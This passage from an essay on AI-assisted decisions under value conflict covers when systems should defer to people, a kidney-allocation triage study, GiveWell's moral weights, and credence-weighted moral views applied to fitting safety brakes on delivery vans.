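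*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for shopping. An agent can buy a $6 pack of batteries by itself, but people should make high-stakes or irreversible decisions themselves, even when their preferences are fairly clear.

People may not want to make the decision themselves. In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave major moral judgements to its donors. When it later asked donors how they would weigh different outcomes, they were typically hesitant and preferred to defer to GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019). People can also be poor judges of what to delegate. Ellis and Huang let participants choose whether an AI would use their past choices or their instructions. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 percent picked the more accurate method, which is not significantly better than chance.

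A routing system also cannot ask a person about every choice of route. For frequent decisions, the person in charge could set a rate once, after seeing how it would change decisions in a sample of real cases, and the system could refer only unusual cases back to that person.

### Acting only when the whole range agrees

Another procedure is for the system to decide alone only when every plausible rate leads to the same decision. Using the health department's range, it would buy any safety measure that cost less than $6.6 million per death prevented, reject any that cost more than $21.5 million, and refer the rest to a person. It would refer the decision about the brakes, which cost $9 million per death prevented. Extending the range down to the drivers' $4 million would send more decisions to people.

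*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on kidneys from dead donors. In the United States, kidneys go to patients on the waiting list in an official order of priority. Nearly 30 percent of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never used, and many deteriorate while the organisations that place them search for someone who will accept them. These organisations can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of order, but this passes over people with higher priority.

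The researchers trained models to estimate p, the probability that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. Keeping a kidney in the official order has a cost of 1 if none of them does. Moving it out of order has a cost of β if one of them would have succeeded, because patients lose their turn for nothing. The expected costs are 1 − p and β × p, so the kidney should stay in order when

p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + β).

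Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, so the threshold was two-thirds. Two simple, readable models each gave a range for p and recommended an action only if the whole range was on one side of the threshold. The system acted if at least one model made a recommendation and the other didn't contradict it. It referred the remaining kidneys for review.

In a test on 21,574 kidneys, the system acted on 93.5 percent and referred the other 6.5 percent. Of the better-quality kidneys that had gone unused, it marked 70 percent for faster placement, though the study can't show how many of those would have gone to patients.

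The 93.5 percent includes some weak decisions. Both models recommended the same action for 79 percent of kidneys, and in those cases their prediction of whether an early offer would succeed was right 85 percent of the time. Where only one model made a recommendation, it was right 57 to 61 percent of the time. A more complex model was right on 70 percent of the kidneys that the system had referred. Requiring both models to agree would have sent more cases to people but avoided many of the errors.

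The ranges also cover only uncertainty about the facts. β sets how much a lost turn counts relative to a wasted kidney, and the researchers fixed it at one value. Suppose a kidney has a 60 percent chance of early acceptance (p = 0.6). At β = 0.5, it should go out of order, because the expected loss is 0.3 if it is moved and 0.4 if it is kept in order. At β = 1, the expected loss from moving it rises to 0.6, so it should stay. A system could therefore be almost certain about p and still make the wrong choice because someone gave it the wrong β. To handle a conflict between official rates and people's choices, it would need a range for β as well.

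The study's audit of past practice may be its most useful part for such conflicts. An AI agent compared the models' 113 decision rules with medical research and recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for interpretation and reversing eight. All eight were rules for departing from the official order, which the agent proposed following instead. Six of them concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Doctors had often refused these donors' kidneys, but recent studies suggest that acute injury alone doesn't necessarily make a transplant less likely to last.

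The audit was exploratory, and doctors would have to confirm its results, but it addressed the conflict by examining why people had behaved as they did. Averaging the official order with the doctors' past refusals would have kept part of what may be an outdated belief. The delivery company could likewise learn more by asking drivers why they accept $400 than by adjusting the weight it gives that figure.

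### Weighting several sources

When the disagreement is about whose values count, an organisation can give each group some influence. GiveWell's "moral weights" are the most fully documented example. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On this scale, preventing a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80, while preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3.

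In early 2019 GiveWell based its weights mainly on its staff's values, with 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. IDinsight then ran its full survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. They put more weight than the staff did on preventing deaths relative to raising incomes, and on young children relative to adults. GiveWell raised both weights to 100. In 2020 it asked roughly 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages.

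GiveWell (2020) combined the sources on age by giving 60 percent of the weight to donors, 10 percent to one employee's values as a stand-in for the staff, and 30 percent to years of life lost, partly as a stand-in for the survey in Ghana and Kenya. It didn't use the survey's age results directly because they were too erratic. For example, people appeared to value 7- and 8-year-olds much more than 6- or 9-year-olds.

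GiveWell relied on donors partly for practical reasons, because they distinguished between newborns and one-year-olds and the other sources didn't. But it also gave donors the most weight because their answers seemed the most plausible. As a result, 70 donors had twice as much influence over the age weights as the people whose children were at risk, who were represented only by a proxy. An organisation that weights sources by how plausible it finds them may be mostly confirming its own views. GiveWell says that its method is partly ad hoc and that it isn't satisfied with it.

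Some survey answers don't fit into an average. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, 38 percent of respondents to the 2019 survey questions on lives and cash always chose to save children's lives, even over $10 million in cash transfers. Taking these answers literally would greatly increase the weight on preventing deaths, but dropping them would ignore more than a third of respondents.

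GiveWell funded new pilots to find out whether better questions would help. Researchers checked that people understood the choices, gave them time to think and tried several ways of encouraging honest answers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan sample still said that no number of cash transfers would be worth one child's life. Some may have been trying to look good, or may not have accepted the question. But some probably meant it, and their answers are not measurement errors that a better survey could remove.

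The exact weights don't always matter. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates very roughly that $10,000 could double 15 people's consumption for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children or prevent two children's deaths from malaria. With weights of 1 for each doubling, 30 for each case of clubfoot and 127 for the death of a child aged one to four, these outcomes are worth 15, 240 and 254 units. Preventing the deaths ranks above doubling consumption unless a death is worth less than 7.5 units, far below any weight GiveWell has used. But cutting the weight on a death by 6 percent would rank correcting clubfoot above preventing the deaths. An AI that used such weights should report which rankings are secure and which would be reversed by a small change in the weights.

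Having AI agents play the different groups doesn't avoid the problem. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) had agents in different hospital roles set priorities for scheduling outpatients. Discussion could erase or even reverse the differences between their roles. In 10 of 16 outpatient cases and 5 of 6 emergency department cases, decisions based on the agents' average weights differed from decisions that allowed for uncertainty in those weights.

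### Treating the rates as rival moral views

The AI could treat the two rates as consequences of different moral views, instead of combining different people's answers. On one view, the company should value every worker's life at the national average, while on the other, it should give drivers what they prefer. The AI would assign each view a credence (the probability that it is correct) and choose the action with the best expected result.

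With a credence of 50 percent in each view, the expected value of preventing a death is

0.5 × $14.1 million + 0.5 × $4 million = $9.05 million,

and the brakes just pass. Yet the earlier calculation with equal weights gave $7.5 million, and the brakes failed. The difference arises because the earlier calculation averaged logarithms to estimate one unknown rate, while this one averages dollars to compare what is at stake on each view. An AI told only to weigh the two numbers equally could justify either answer.

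Averaging in dollars also lets an extreme view dominate the result. If the AI gives even 10 percent credence to the view that a life is worth $1 billion, this adds $100 million to the expected value, and almost every safety measure passes a cost-benefit test. Some of the Kenyan respondents held that no sum is enough, and any credence in that view would determine every decision. It also isn't clear that a dollar means the same thing on both views, since money measures what people want on one and expresses a duty to them on the other.

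An organisation can instead set aside part of its budget for each view. GiveWell considered reserving money for grants that satisfy "other reasonable moral weights", which would keep any one view from dominating. However, some of the money may then go to uses that most people in the organisation consider second best.

Sometimes an AI can find an option that both views support. Suppose that on the company's most dangerous routes, the brakes would cut a driver's yearly risk of death by 2.5 in 10,000. They would cost $3.6 million per death prevented, which is worthwhile even at the drivers' own value of $4 million. The company could fit the brakes to those vans first without deciding which view is right.

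### When pedestrians bear the risk

Now suppose the brakes protect only people crossing the street, at the same cost of $9 million per expected death prevented. The drivers' $400 premium is no evidence of what pedestrians would accept, and they haven't agreed to the risk.

| Procedure | If only drivers are at risk | If only pedestrians are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use the health department's central value | Fit the brakes | Fit the brakes |
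| Follow the choice of those at risk | Let each driver decide | Not possible for each passer-by |
| Pool estimates by reliability | Fit them, at $9.6 million | Fit them, because only the $14.1 million remains |
| Pool estimates equally | Don't fit them, at $7.5 million | Fit them, for the same reason |
| Report the break-even value | Drivers decide | A public body decides, because the company has a stake |
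| Act only if the official range agrees | Refer the decision | Refer the decision |

Most vans endanger both drivers and pedestrians. If the company values drivers' lives at $4 million and pedestrians' at $14.1 million, the brakes pass a cost-benefit test when pedestrians make up at least half of the deaths prevented. Many people would object to using different values for two people endangered by the same van. The lower value is defensible only as a way of respecting what drivers want for themselves, and only if they have had a real chance to choose the brakes. Otherwise the company should use the official value for both.

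The routing system would do best to treat the official value as a minimum for pedestrians, because the vans add a new danger to the street. The company could ask the city's transport authority to approve a rate for its routes, which would give residents someone to complain to. But the vans would keep running while the authority decided, so the system would need a default. Fitting the brakes is the better default because a death can't be undone, while the company can stop paying $900 a year if the authority says no.
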